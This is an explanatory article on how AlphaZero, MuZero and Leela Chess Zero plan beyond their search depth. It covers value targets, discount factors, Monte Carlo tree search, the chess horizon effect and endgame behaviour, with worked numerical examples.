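# How far ahead AlphaZero and MuZero plan: value targets, discounting and search depth

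## How a short search can act on distant consequences

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind developed in the late 2010s. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its successor, MuZero, plans without the rules by learning a model of the game as it plays and searching inside that model. DeepMind applied it to Atari video games as well as board games. To pick a move, both programs explore possible continuations from the current position and stop after a limited number of moves. A neural network then estimates how the game will go from each stopping point.

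A program that searches ten moves ahead can still take account of move forty if its network learned from games that went on that long, because the network's estimate of the position where the search stops can reflect those later moves. How far ahead the program's choices reach therefore depends on several quantities, not only on search depth.

### Rewards, returns and values

Both programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and collecting numerical scores. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the standard terms. An agent (the learner and decision-maker) interacts with an environment (everything outside it). At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of the situation complete enough that earlier history adds nothing to it, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a number called the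 reward. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a single game. The agent tries to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards from now until the episode ends.

The chapter gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, so any nonzero reward comes only when the game is over. If the designer also rewarded captures, the program might take pieces and still lose the game.

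Video games usually pay out points along the way and can run for thousands of steps. There designers commonly apply a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, but with γ = 0.9 a delay of ten steps cuts its weight to about a third.

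A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. The optimal value, written v*, is the highest value that any policy can reach from a state. In AlphaZero and MuZero, a single neural network outputs both a policy and a value. The part that assigns probabilities to the next moves is called the policy network, and the part that estimates the future return is called the value network.

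### Scoring a line that stops early

Programs that search and then estimate are much older than AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero and MuZero keep this pairing but replace the handwritten evaluation function with a value network.

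Suppose the search follows a line of d moves, collects the rewards r₁ to r_d along it and stops at a position s_d, the leaf. The score of the line is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^d\, v(s_d)$$

where v(s_d) is the estimated value of the leaf. Everything that happens after step d enters the choice through that last term.

Suppose the value estimates are exact, v = v*, and the search looks only one move ahead. An action with immediate reward r that leads to state s′ scores r + γv*(s′). Since v*(s′) is the best return available from s′ onwards, this score is the best return an agent can get if it starts with that action. The action with the highest score is therefore optimal, and an agent that repeats the procedure in each new state plays optimally to the end. A deeper search would not change the scores, because it would only replace v*(s′) with the highest score among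 the actions available in s′, which is the same number. The same argument holds in two-player games, where the opponent chooses the lowest score on alternate moves, and in problems with chance events, where the search averages over outcomes.

Search depth starts to matter when the value estimates are wrong. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the score of a d-step line is off by at most γ^d·ε, and the move the search picks is worse than the best one by at most 2γ^d·ε. With γ = 0.9, ten steps of search reduce the maximum error in a line's score to about 35 percent of ε. With γ = 0.997, MuZero's setting on Atari, ten steps reduce it by only 3 percent, and in chess, where AlphaZero does not discount, they do not reduce it at all. Any further gain from deeper search has to come from reaching positions that the network evaluates more accurately, or the end of the game, where no estimate is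 needed.

AlphaZero also differs from the exact case in what its network estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines the network's value as an estimate of the expected final outcome of a position, and those outcomes come from the program's own games. Even a perfect fit would therefore give the value of AlphaZero's own play, not v*, the value of best play. Such values are still useful. In the standard single-agent theory, an agent that looks one move ahead with a policy's exact values, and takes the best-scoring action, does at least as well as that policy.

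### Monte Carlo tree search

The number of possible lines multiplies with every move, so no program can follow them all for long. The classical method, minimax, tries every move within its range because an attack may lie behind a harmless-looking one. AlphaZero and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines and deliberately leaves many moves out. It builds a tree of positions, with the current position at the root, through repeated simulations. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version in MuZero, and each simulation there has four stages:

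1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves down the tree. At each position it favours actions that have scored well so far, that the policy network considers likely, and that few earlier simulations have tried.
2. Expansion: when it arrives at an action that no simulation has taken from that position, it adds the resulting position to the tree as a new leaf.
3. Leaf evaluation: the value network estimates the return from the new leaf. MuZero's model also predicts the reward for the step that led there.
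4. Backup: the search combines the rewards along the path with the discounted leaf value, as in the formula above, and updates the running average at every position it passed through.

When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. This can take few simulations. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero 50 per move on Atari games and 150 for Go on a 9×9 board. If the search spread 50 simulations evenly over all moves, it would barely get past the second or third step in most games, so the tree reaches further only along the few lines that the networks favour. AlphaZero searched far more, about 80,000 positions a second in chess. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine and its opponent in DeepMind's tests, examined 70 million a second.

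AlphaZero's search evaluates each leaf with the value network, which contains what the program has learned about distant consequences. It does not play games out from the leaf. The words "Monte Carlo" refer to an older practice, in which the program played random games from each leaf to the end and averaged the results, and some early commentators assumed that AlphaZero did the same. Dana Mackenzie's blog post *How AlphaZero Wins* (2017) attributed the program's long-range sacrifices to hundreds of random games from each position, and readers corrected the point in the comments.

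### A fork with a distant win

Suppose an agent is at a fork between two corridors. The left one leads to a win on the fortieth step, worth a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards in either corridor. The search looks three steps ahead.

If every leaf scores zero, both lines total zero, so the search cannot distinguish between the corridors and the agent picks one arbitrarily. More simulations would not help, because any three-step line ends 37 steps before the only event that matters.

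A value function trained on final results can replace the zeros. The agent has walked both corridors many times in training, and after each episode the learning procedure gave every position along the way the final result as its value target, the number the network should predict there. Positions in the left corridor received a 1 and positions in the right corridor a 0. With this value function and no discounting, the three-step line to the left scores 1 and the line to the right scores 0, so the win on step 40 decides the choice even though the search is still only three steps deep.

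This works only if the agent sometimes reached the win during training. If it had always turned back before the end of the left corridor, every target there would be zero, and the trained network would be no better than the blank one.

A learning procedure need not wait for the end of the episode. It can count a limited number of observed rewards and let an existing value estimate stand in for the rest, a technique called bootstrapping. The result is an n-step return:

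$$z_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n v_{t+n}$$

For Atari, MuZero trains its value network on targets of this form, with n = 10 and the estimate v taken from its own search. Rewards more than ten steps away can still affect the target through v, because value estimates spread backwards over successive rounds of training. In the fork, suppose all estimates start at zero. In the first round, only positions within ten steps of the win have the reward inside their window, and they learn a positive value. In the second round, positions up to twenty steps away receive targets that contain those new estimates. The leaf of the left-hand search is 37 steps from the win, so its estimate becomes positive in the fourth round. Each round's targets also include any errors in the previous round's estimates.

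### The horizon effect

Chess programmers faced the problem of estimating the value of leaf positions decades earlier. The best programs of the early 1970s searched about five plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scored each end position with a static evaluation function, a handwritten formula that counted pieces and added terms for features such as control of open files. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. In his paper *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, he traced them to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules that end the search. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives worked examples.

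In the best known of them, White has a bishop that Black's pawns are about to trap. Any human player notices this at once, according to ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. A program that searches three plies first considers retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn, White makes a third move, and the evaluation correctly reflects that the bishop will be lost. The program then considers a pawn advance that attacks a black knight. Black captures the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the search stops. At that leaf the program checks only for captures, and none wins the bishop immediately, so it evaluates the bishop as safe. It therefore plays the pawn advance and loses a pawn without saving the bishop. On its next turn the bishop is still threatened, and now a rook sacrifice postpones the loss again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from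 a comfortable lead to a hopeless position.

He called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive one, in which a program takes an advantage too early because the larger gain lies beyond the last ply it searches. In one of his endgames, White can force a pawn to promote to a queen with two quiet bishop moves. A three-ply search pushes the pawn immediately and wins only a knight for it.

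In the bishop example, the error is in the leaf value v(s_d), which scores a position with a doomed bishop as if the bishop were safe. Because the search looks for the highest score, it favors lines whose last position the evaluation overrates, such as the one with the delaying pawn move. With exact leaf values, the delay would gain nothing at any depth. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the strongest program of the late 1960s, tried to push the horizon back by extending the most promising line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner objected that this catches threats one move away but misses slower ones, and he concluded that shifting the horizon could not solve the problem.

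The engines that AlphaZero faced searched far deeper, but they also relied on evaluating the positions where their search stopped. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored positions from handcrafted features such as pawn structure and king safety, after extending the search to resolve pending captures and checks. Mackenzie's post examines a game in which AlphaZero gave up a piece for a pawn on move 30. He gave the position to Rybka, another conventional engine, which rated it equal after 16 plies. He then restarted the analysis from the end of those 16 plies, and Rybka's evaluation favoured White by 0.4 of a pawn only after another 15 plies, or 31 in all. He guessed that Stockfish's search had also been too shallow to detect the advantage. The example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it, because it relies on one of ten games that DeepMind selected for publication and on a guess about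 Stockfish's depth.

### Search depth, value target and discount

Three quantities could each be called "how far ahead the program looks". Search depth is the number of moves from the current position to a leaf. The value target covers the rest of the game if it is the final result, or n observed rewards plus an estimate if it is an n-step return. The discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), summarises how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 333 for γ = 0.997. A reward that many steps away still keeps a little over a third of its weight, and later rewards also count.

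No single one of value targets, discounting and search depth determines what a program will do. The effective planning horizon is how far ahead a consequence can lie and still change which action the system picks. To find it, one can vary a distant event, hold everything else fixed and check whether the choice changes.

Adding a consolation prize of 0.05 on the third step of the right-hand corridor makes the fork suitable for that test. The search stays at three steps while the win on the left moves further away. The table gives the furthest step at which the win still leads the agent to go left, assuming that the value function fits its target perfectly.

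| What the leaf value counts | γ | Discount horizon | Last step at which the win decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero everywhere) | 1 | unlimited | 3 |
| The next ten rewards, with no estimate beyond | 1 | unlimited | 13 |
| The full discounted return | 0.9 | 10 | 31 |
| The full discounted return | 0.997 | 333 | 1,000 |
| The full return | 1 | unlimited | no limit |

The search depth is 3 in every row. In the second row the limit is sharp, because the target sums ten rewards without bootstrapping and so excludes all later rewards. In the third, the agent still responds to a win at three times the discount horizon, because a reward of 1 can be discounted heavily before it falls below the discounted consolation prize of 0.05. A larger consolation prize would shorten that distance and a smaller one would lengthen it, so the effective planning horizon depends on both the system and the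 situation. Errors in the value network also shorten it. With γ = 0.9, the win on step 40 is worth only 0.016 at the fork, and a network with errors of 0.05 could not reliably distinguish that from zero, even if the right-hand corridor were empty.

The phrase also has a narrower use. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat the planning horizon and the discount factor as interchangeable, and note that tree-search planners usually set the horizon to 1/(1 − γ). This is reasonable for a planner with no learned value at its leaves, because a search that stops at that depth counts nothing beyond it, so its depth and horizon are the same. With a learned leaf value the two can differ, so 1/(1 − γ) needs its own name.

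Jiang and colleagues also found that a longer horizon can make a planner worse. They generated 1,000 small random decision problems, estimated a model of each from limited data and planned in that model with different discount factors. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below the 0.99 they used to judge performance, and it rose as the data grew. A planner that gives more weight to distant rewards is also more affected by the model's mistakes about them. They repeated the test with search depth, using UCT, an early form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. The planner always collected the most reward at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as they raised the number of sampled lines from 5,000 to 100,000.

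## AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go: training on the final result

In the fork, once the leaf value counted the full return without discounting, a win at any distance decided the choice. AlphaZero trains its value network on such a target, the final result of the game. Because this target doesn't depend on how long the game took, programs built this way can take a very long time to finish a game they have already won.

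### The self-play loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and learns only from self-play. In the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, the cycle has five steps:

1. At each position s_t the program runs 800 simulations of tree search with the current network. The share of simulations that went through each legal move forms a list of probabilities, π_t.
2. The program draws its move at random from π_t, so it plays a move that received 60 percent of the simulations 60 percent of the time. It also adds random noise to the policy network's probabilities at the root, which makes the search try some moves it would otherwise ignore.
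3. Both sides carry on like this until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. The program stores every position of the game together with its π_t and with z, taken from the viewpoint of the player to move.
5. Training adjusts the network on these records, and the next games use the new parameters at once.

If White wins, every position with White to move gets the label +1 and every position with Black to move gets −1, however many moves remain in the game.

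For each stored position the network produces a list of move probabilities p and a value v, and training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network predicted 0.2, this term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The middle term is smallest when p equals π, so it pushes the policy network towards the search's move probabilities. The last term penalises large parameters θ, with strength set by a constant c, to keep the network from memorising its data.

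The chess run took nine hours and used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate 44 million games. Training made 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 65 positions per game. The shogi run generated 24 million games and the Go run 21 million.

Some AlphaZero games get a label without reaching checkmate or a drawn position on the board. AlphaZero stops chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length and scores them as draws, and some games end by resignation. AlphaZero uses the settings of the Go program AlphaGo Zero unless its preprint states otherwise, and AlphaGo Zero resigned when the values in its search fell below a threshold. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero played 10 percent of its games to the end regardless and used them to set the threshold so that fewer than 5 percent of resignations came in games it could have won.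 The label of a resigned game depends on the program's own value estimate, so training on the final result still involves a little bootstrapping.

### What the value network learns to estimate

The squared error is smallest at the average. Suppose a hundred self-play games pass through very similar positions, and the player to move wins 50 of them, draws 40 and loses 10. The average result is 0.4, and no other prediction gives a lower total error over those hundred games. The network therefore learns

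$$v(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s\,]$$

which is the expected result from position s if both sides go on playing as AlphaZero plays in training. With no discount, the result counts in full however many moves remain.

The value network learns from the results of training games, in which AlphaZero chooses its moves with some randomness and runs only 800 simulations per move. In a match, the program always plays the most-visited move and searches about 4.8 million positions in a minute. The network's estimates therefore reflect weaker and more erratic play than that of the program using them.

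The value target covers far more of the game than the search does. A typical chess game lasts about 80 plies, with about 35 legal moves at each, and a Go game lasts about 150 plies, with about 250 legal moves at each. If 800 simulations were spread evenly, they would not cover every two-ply sequence in chess. For most of the game, even the lines that the policy network favours stop long before the game ends.

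Labels taken from the final result are noisy. If a player handles the opening perfectly but blunders on move 70 and loses, the opening positions are still labelled −1. Only averaging over many games removes this noise, because positions from the same game share one label. DeepMind ran into the problem with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* reports that a value network trained on complete human games had a mean squared error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised results. When DeepMind trained instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

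AlphaZero goes back to using many positions per game, but it averages over tens of millions of games. Its single network also has to predict both moves and results. In a separate test on human games, the AlphaGo Zero team avoided the overfitting by combining the two tasks in one network and giving the value error a low weight.

### One backup in numbers

Suppose White is choosing between capturing a pawn (move A) and making a quiet rook move (move B). Capturing the pawn leads to an endgame that White usually loses about forty moves later. The search tree is three plies deep so far, so none of its lines reaches that loss.

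For each move the search stores a visit count N, the sum W of the leaf values that came back through the move, their average Q = W/N, and the policy network's probability P. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, written by the developers of an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gives the rule for choosing where the next simulation goes. It takes the move with the highest

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

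where N_total counts the visits to the parent position and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and seven simulations so far, the numbers might be these:

| Move | P | N | W | Q | Exploration bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, take the pawn | 0.6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| B, quiet rook move | 0.4 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The eighth simulation follows A. Black replies, White moves again, and the search reaches a new leaf with Black to move. The network values this leaf at +0.5 for Black, or −0.5 for White. This estimate would be consistent with White winning 10, drawing 30 and losing 60 of 100 similar self-play games.

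The backup carries −0.5 to the root, reversing the sign at each position where Black is to move. Move A now has N = 5 and W = 0.30, so its average falls from 0.20 to 0.06. Both exploration bonuses are now 0.28, which gives A a score of 0.34 and B a score of 0.43, so the ninth simulation goes to B, the rook move. An endgame forty moves away has changed which move the search explores, although the search has examined no positions beyond White's next move.

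If A's average later settles near −0.35 and B's near 0.28, the rule gives A only about 25 of the 800 simulations. The program almost always plays the rook move, and the recorded π is about 0.03 for A and 0.97 for B. Training then moves the policy network, which had given the capture a probability of 0.6, towards these values. After that, the distant endgame also affects which moves the search tries first.

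Averaging protects the search against single bad estimates. If one leaf among a hundred is too high by 0.5, the average rises by 0.005. Conventional chess engines use minimax, which takes the best line's leaf value without averaging, and Silver and colleagues argue that it therefore carries the largest errors up to the root. Minimax chose Berliner's delaying pawn move because of such an error. The weakness of averaging is that a single refutation needs many simulations before it outweighs the optimistic leaves around it.

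### AlphaGo's play-outs

AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, reached the end of the game more literally. At each leaf it consulted a value network and also played the game out to the finish with a very fast, simple policy. It then combined the estimate v with the result of the play-out, z_L:

$$V = (1 - \lambda)\,v + \lambda\, z_L$$

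With λ = 0.5, a leaf that the network rated at 0.3 scored −0.35 if its play-out ended in a loss. One play-out gives little information, but the search averaged the results of many thousands.

The fast policy took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network, so a 150-move play-out with the fast policy took about a third of a millisecond instead of almost half a second. The fast policy was less accurate, matching a human expert's move 24 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the full network.

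Silver and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo in a tournament. With the value network alone (λ = 0), AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program they tested. An even mixture of the value network and play-outs was stronger still, winning at least 95 percent of its games against the other variants. They suggested that the two estimates complement each other, because the network approximates the result of strong play and the play-out gives the exact result of weak play.

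AlphaGo Zero dropped the play-outs and evaluated every leaf with its network alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Several things changed between the programs, so the score doesn't measure the effect of removing the play-outs. A newer type of network added more than 600 points of Elo rating, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four.

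The value target also changed. AlphaGo's published value network learned from games that its policy network played without search. AlphaGo Zero learned from games in which the program chose each move with 1,600 simulations, so its labels recorded the results of much better play. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm, but it still used play-outs and handcrafted input features and was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Play-outs were evidently unnecessary at that level, though the match doesn't show their effect separately from that of the human data.

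### The 2017 matches

DeepMind tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Twenty-five of the chess wins came with the white pieces. AlphaZero examined only one position for every 875 that Stockfish did.

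Chess programmers disputed the match conditions as soon as the preprint appeared. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 gigabyte of hash memory, which stores positions the engine has already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that this was far too little memory for so many threads. He also pointed out that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, and that the version was a year old. The hardware was also difficult to compare because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs. In December 2018 DeepMind published a revised paper in *Science* with a longer match at tournament time controls. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8 and lost 6.

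The matches show that better leaf estimates and a more selective search can make up for examining far fewer positions. They don't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from training on final results, because AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluation, search method, move selection and hardware. Earlier chess programs that learned their evaluations, such as KnightCap and Giraffe, trained on values from later searches instead of final results, but they differ from AlphaZero in many other ways.

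### Won games that do not end

The final result is the same whether a win takes 5 moves or 100. If both wins are certain, a perfect value network assigns both the value 1, so its output gives the search no reason to prefer the shorter one.

When every reasonable move has a Q close to 1, the exploration bonus determines where the simulations go, and that bonus depends on the policy network's probabilities. The network learned those probabilities from earlier searches in which no move stood out either. The program may therefore bring its king closer to the enemy pawns or move a rook back and forth. Players of Leela Chess Zero call this "shuffling" or "trolling".

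Chess's 50-move rule puts some pressure on AlphaZero to finish. The rule allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and AlphaZero's training treats this draw as automatic. The network receives a count of these moves as an input, so it can learn that a winning position loses value as the count approaches 50. A program that is shuffling its pieces has to make progress before then, but one pawn move resets the count.

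Mistakes in play also lower the value of long wins. Suppose the winning side has a 0.5 percent chance of spoiling the win on each move. It then wins 97.5 percent of games that need 5 more moves but only 61 percent of those that need 100, so the value network learns to rate shorter wins higher. This effect weakens as the program plays better. With a 0.01 percent chance per move, the figures are 99.95 and 99.0 percent, a gap small enough for ordinary network errors to hide.

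AlphaZero's search scores a checkmate as exactly 1, while the value network's output for a winning position only approaches 1. A line that ends in mate therefore scores slightly higher than one that merely looks won. This gives the program a reason to prefer the mate, but only when the search is deep enough to find it.

Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a related failure involving endgame tablebases, which are databases that hold the exact result of every position with few pieces, computed backwards from checkmate. Leela's version 0.17 could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only immediately after a capture or a pawn move, and it could not yet use the tables that guide a player towards the next such move. With seven pieces on the board and a 99 percent chance of winning, Leela would give away material to reach a six-piece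 position that the tables listed as won. It then had to win that position unaided, and it was "not rare" for the game to end in a draw or a loss that Leela would have avoided without the tables.

The search compared 99 percent, an estimate of how Leela's own games turn out, with 100 percent, the value of perfect play, v*. Leela could not play perfectly from that position. The target the network had learned was more useful for this choice because it allowed for the program's own mistakes.

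### A check against exact results

Tablebases can also be used to measure how often such a program makes mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions in all. They counted a move as a mistake if, under perfect play, it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

With 400 simulations per move, the stronger of the two networks made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions, and none were in endgames with three pieces. Without search, the policy network's first choice was wrong about 47,600 times, so this small search removed over 98 percent of the errors.

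They also sorted the positions by distance. For a won position, this was the number of plies to mate, and for a drawn position, the longest mate that a wrong move would allow. In the endgame of queen against rook, 400 simulations corrected all of the policy network's errors at short distances. Errors remained only at longer distances, and beyond a certain distance the error rate followed no simple pattern. Search depth makes a clear difference here because a short search can reach the end of the game and replace the network's estimate with the actual result.

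Further from the end of the game, the network's errors can mislead the search for a long time. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network rated the drawing move at 0.91 and the better-rated winning move at 0.85, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations before it chose a win. In another position, a winning pawn move started at 0.11 and a drawing king move at 0.15. Around simulation 2,200, the tree became deep enough to confirm the win and the pawn move's average jumped. The program played the pawn move from simulation 2,700 on. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, extends the tests to samples from a five-piece endgame. It finds that search can make play worse than the policy network alone when the value network is consistently wrong throughout the positions below a move.

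These counts leave out speed. A program can keep a won position won for 49 moves without making progress, and this measure records no mistakes, but after one more such move the game may be drawn under the 50-move rule. Haque and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave for future work how often Leela lengthens the path to mate or runs into the rule. The evidence for slow play therefore comes mainly from Leela's developers and users, who observed it in games, and nobody in these sources measured how many moves it adds.

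### Leela's extra outputs

Leela's developers twice changed what the network predicts, in version 0.21 (February 2019) and version 0.25 (April 2020), according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Both changes were easy to make because the self-play records already contain the data needed to train the new outputs.

The earlier change replaced the single value with three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. AlphaZero's v treats a draw as halfway between a win and a loss, so v = 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) illustrates the difference with two drawn games against Stockfish from the final of a computer championship. In the first, Leela gave both sides solid winning chances up to move 50, and the probability of a draw stayed below one half. In the second,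 Leela predicted a draw almost from the start. Stockfish rated the first game at exactly 0.0 from move 22 on.

Separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss describe the position better than a single value, but they don't make the program prefer faster wins. The search still needs one number per position, and in the simplest version it uses the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. An output of 39.5 percent wins, 32.4 percent draws and 28.1 percent losses becomes 0.114. A certain win still has the value 1, however many moves it takes.

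The later change added a moves-left output, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. Its training target is the number of moves that actually remained in the self-play game, which z does not include. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists the intended uses. The search could choose the shorter of two wins, and doing so during self-play would give the policy network training games with less shuffling. The output could also help the program manage its thinking time.

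The search uses the prediction as a small bonus that favours moves leading to shorter games when the program is ahead and longer games when it is behind. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, by yurikvelo and brianr, a user reported that the output doesn't seem to add playing strength but tends to reduce trolling (drawing out won games). This is one person's impression, without match data, but it is plausible because a faster win earns no extra points.

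### What discounting would cost

Discounting at γ = 0.99 per move would also make the program strongly prefer quick wins, since a win in 5 moves would be worth 0.951 and a win in 100 moves 0.366. It would change how the program treats risk as well.

Suppose one line wins for certain in 100 moves. Another wins in 10 moves with a probability of 41 percent and is otherwise drawn. The discounted values are

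$$1 \times 0.99^{100} = 0.366 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.41 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.371$$

and the program picks the gamble. It gives up a certain win for a 59 percent chance of a draw. AlphaZero's undiscounted target values the lines at 1 and 0.41 and gets the choice right.

Lost positions produce the reverse mistake. Suppose one line is certain to lose in 100 moves, while another draws with a probability of 59 percent and otherwise loses in 10 moves. With the same discount, the first line is worth −0.366 and the second −0.371, so the program chooses the certain loss because it comes later.

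A weaker discount reduces both the damage and the preference for speed. A quick win with probability p has a higher discounted value than the certain slow one if p is greater than γ^100/γ^10 = γ^90. The table gives this break-even probability for several discount factors, along with the difference in value between certain wins in 5 and 100 moves.

| γ per move | Gap between a win in 5 moves and a win in 100 | Chance of a 10-move win that outweighs a certain win in 100 |
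|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.585 | 40.5% |
| 0.997 | 0.245 | 76.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.090 | 91.4% |
| 0.9999 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

At γ = 0.9999 the program would hardly ever accept a bad gamble to win sooner, but winning in 5 moves would score only 0.009 more than winning in 100. A value network with errors of a few hundredths would not reliably show that difference.

A moves-left bonus avoids most of this trade-off. The network learns the length of the game separately, in moves, so the result keeps its full weight however far away it is. Developers can also cap the bonus. If it can change a move's score by at most 0.02 in either direction, it can't make up for a difference in expected result of more than 0.04, and a 41 percent chance of winning would still score far below a certain win.

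## MuZero on Atari: ten-step returns and a discount of 0.997

MuZero discounts every reward on Atari, although discounting would make a chess program accept bad gambles. An Atari game can run for 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions, and awards points along the way, so there is no single result to learn from. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's value network on ten observed rewards plus an estimate of all later rewards. Ten decisions take two thirds of a second, but the network can still learn to take into account rewards half a minute away, and the discount factor determines how much weight they get.

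### The three learned functions

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess to find the position after each move. MuZero doesn't have the rules of a video game, so it learns three functions that take their place:

- The representation function h turns past observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). On Atari its input is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them. Its output is a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.
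- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k). It contains the policy network and the value network.

At each decision, MuZero applies h once, to the real screen. The tree search then applies g for every new step and f at every new leaf. For a line of seven actions, the search applies g seven times in a row, with no new screen image in between.

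MuZero's hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, moves and values. Training doesn't require the model to reproduce every pixel, which would use much of its capacity on details such as background scenery.

MuZero's search also relies on the learned model instead of the rules at the end of a game. AlphaZero's search stops at a checkmate and scores it as exactly 1, but MuZero's always uses the value network's output and can continue past the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same value. A checkmate in MuZero's tree is therefore not guaranteed to score higher than a position that only looks won.

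### What the loss compares

Each training example starts from a position t in a stored game. The network encodes the screen at t and then runs the dynamics function five times, using the five actions that the program really took. This number of steps, K, is the unroll length. At every step the loss compares the network's outputs with the record of what happened k steps later:

$$\text{loss}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k) \right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

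The first error is the gap between the predicted and observed rewards at step k. The second is the gap between the predicted value and the value target for position t + k, and the third is the gap between the predicted move probabilities and those the search produced there. The last term is AlphaZero's penalty on large parameters.

At k = 3, for example, the network's only input since the screen at t is three actions. It has to output the reward, move probabilities and value for position t + 3. The errors pass back through every step, so training adjusts h, g and f together.

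This trains the value network on hidden states produced by g, the only kind it evaluates at the leaves of a search. Training covers only five steps of g, so at a leaf eight steps deep, the network evaluates a hidden state further from a real screen than any it was trained on.

### Ten rewards and an estimate

In Atari, MuZero's value target for position t is a ten-step return with a discount of γ = 0.997. It adds the next ten observed rewards, discounted, to 0.997¹⁰ times the search value at position t + 10. The search value is the average return estimated by the search that MuZero ran at that position to choose its next action.

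Suppose the program collects 10 points on the third step and 50 on the eighth, and the search at t + 10 estimates a further 400. The target is

$$0.997^2 \times 10 + 0.997^7 \times 50 + 0.997^{10} \times 400 = 9.9 + 49.0 + 388.2 = 447.1$$

The observed rewards supply 59 points of this and the estimate supplies 388. It isn't unusual for most of the total to come from the estimate. If a game gave one point on every decision forever, the full discounted return would be 333.3. The next ten rewards would contribute 9.9 of that, and the estimate would supply the other 97 percent.

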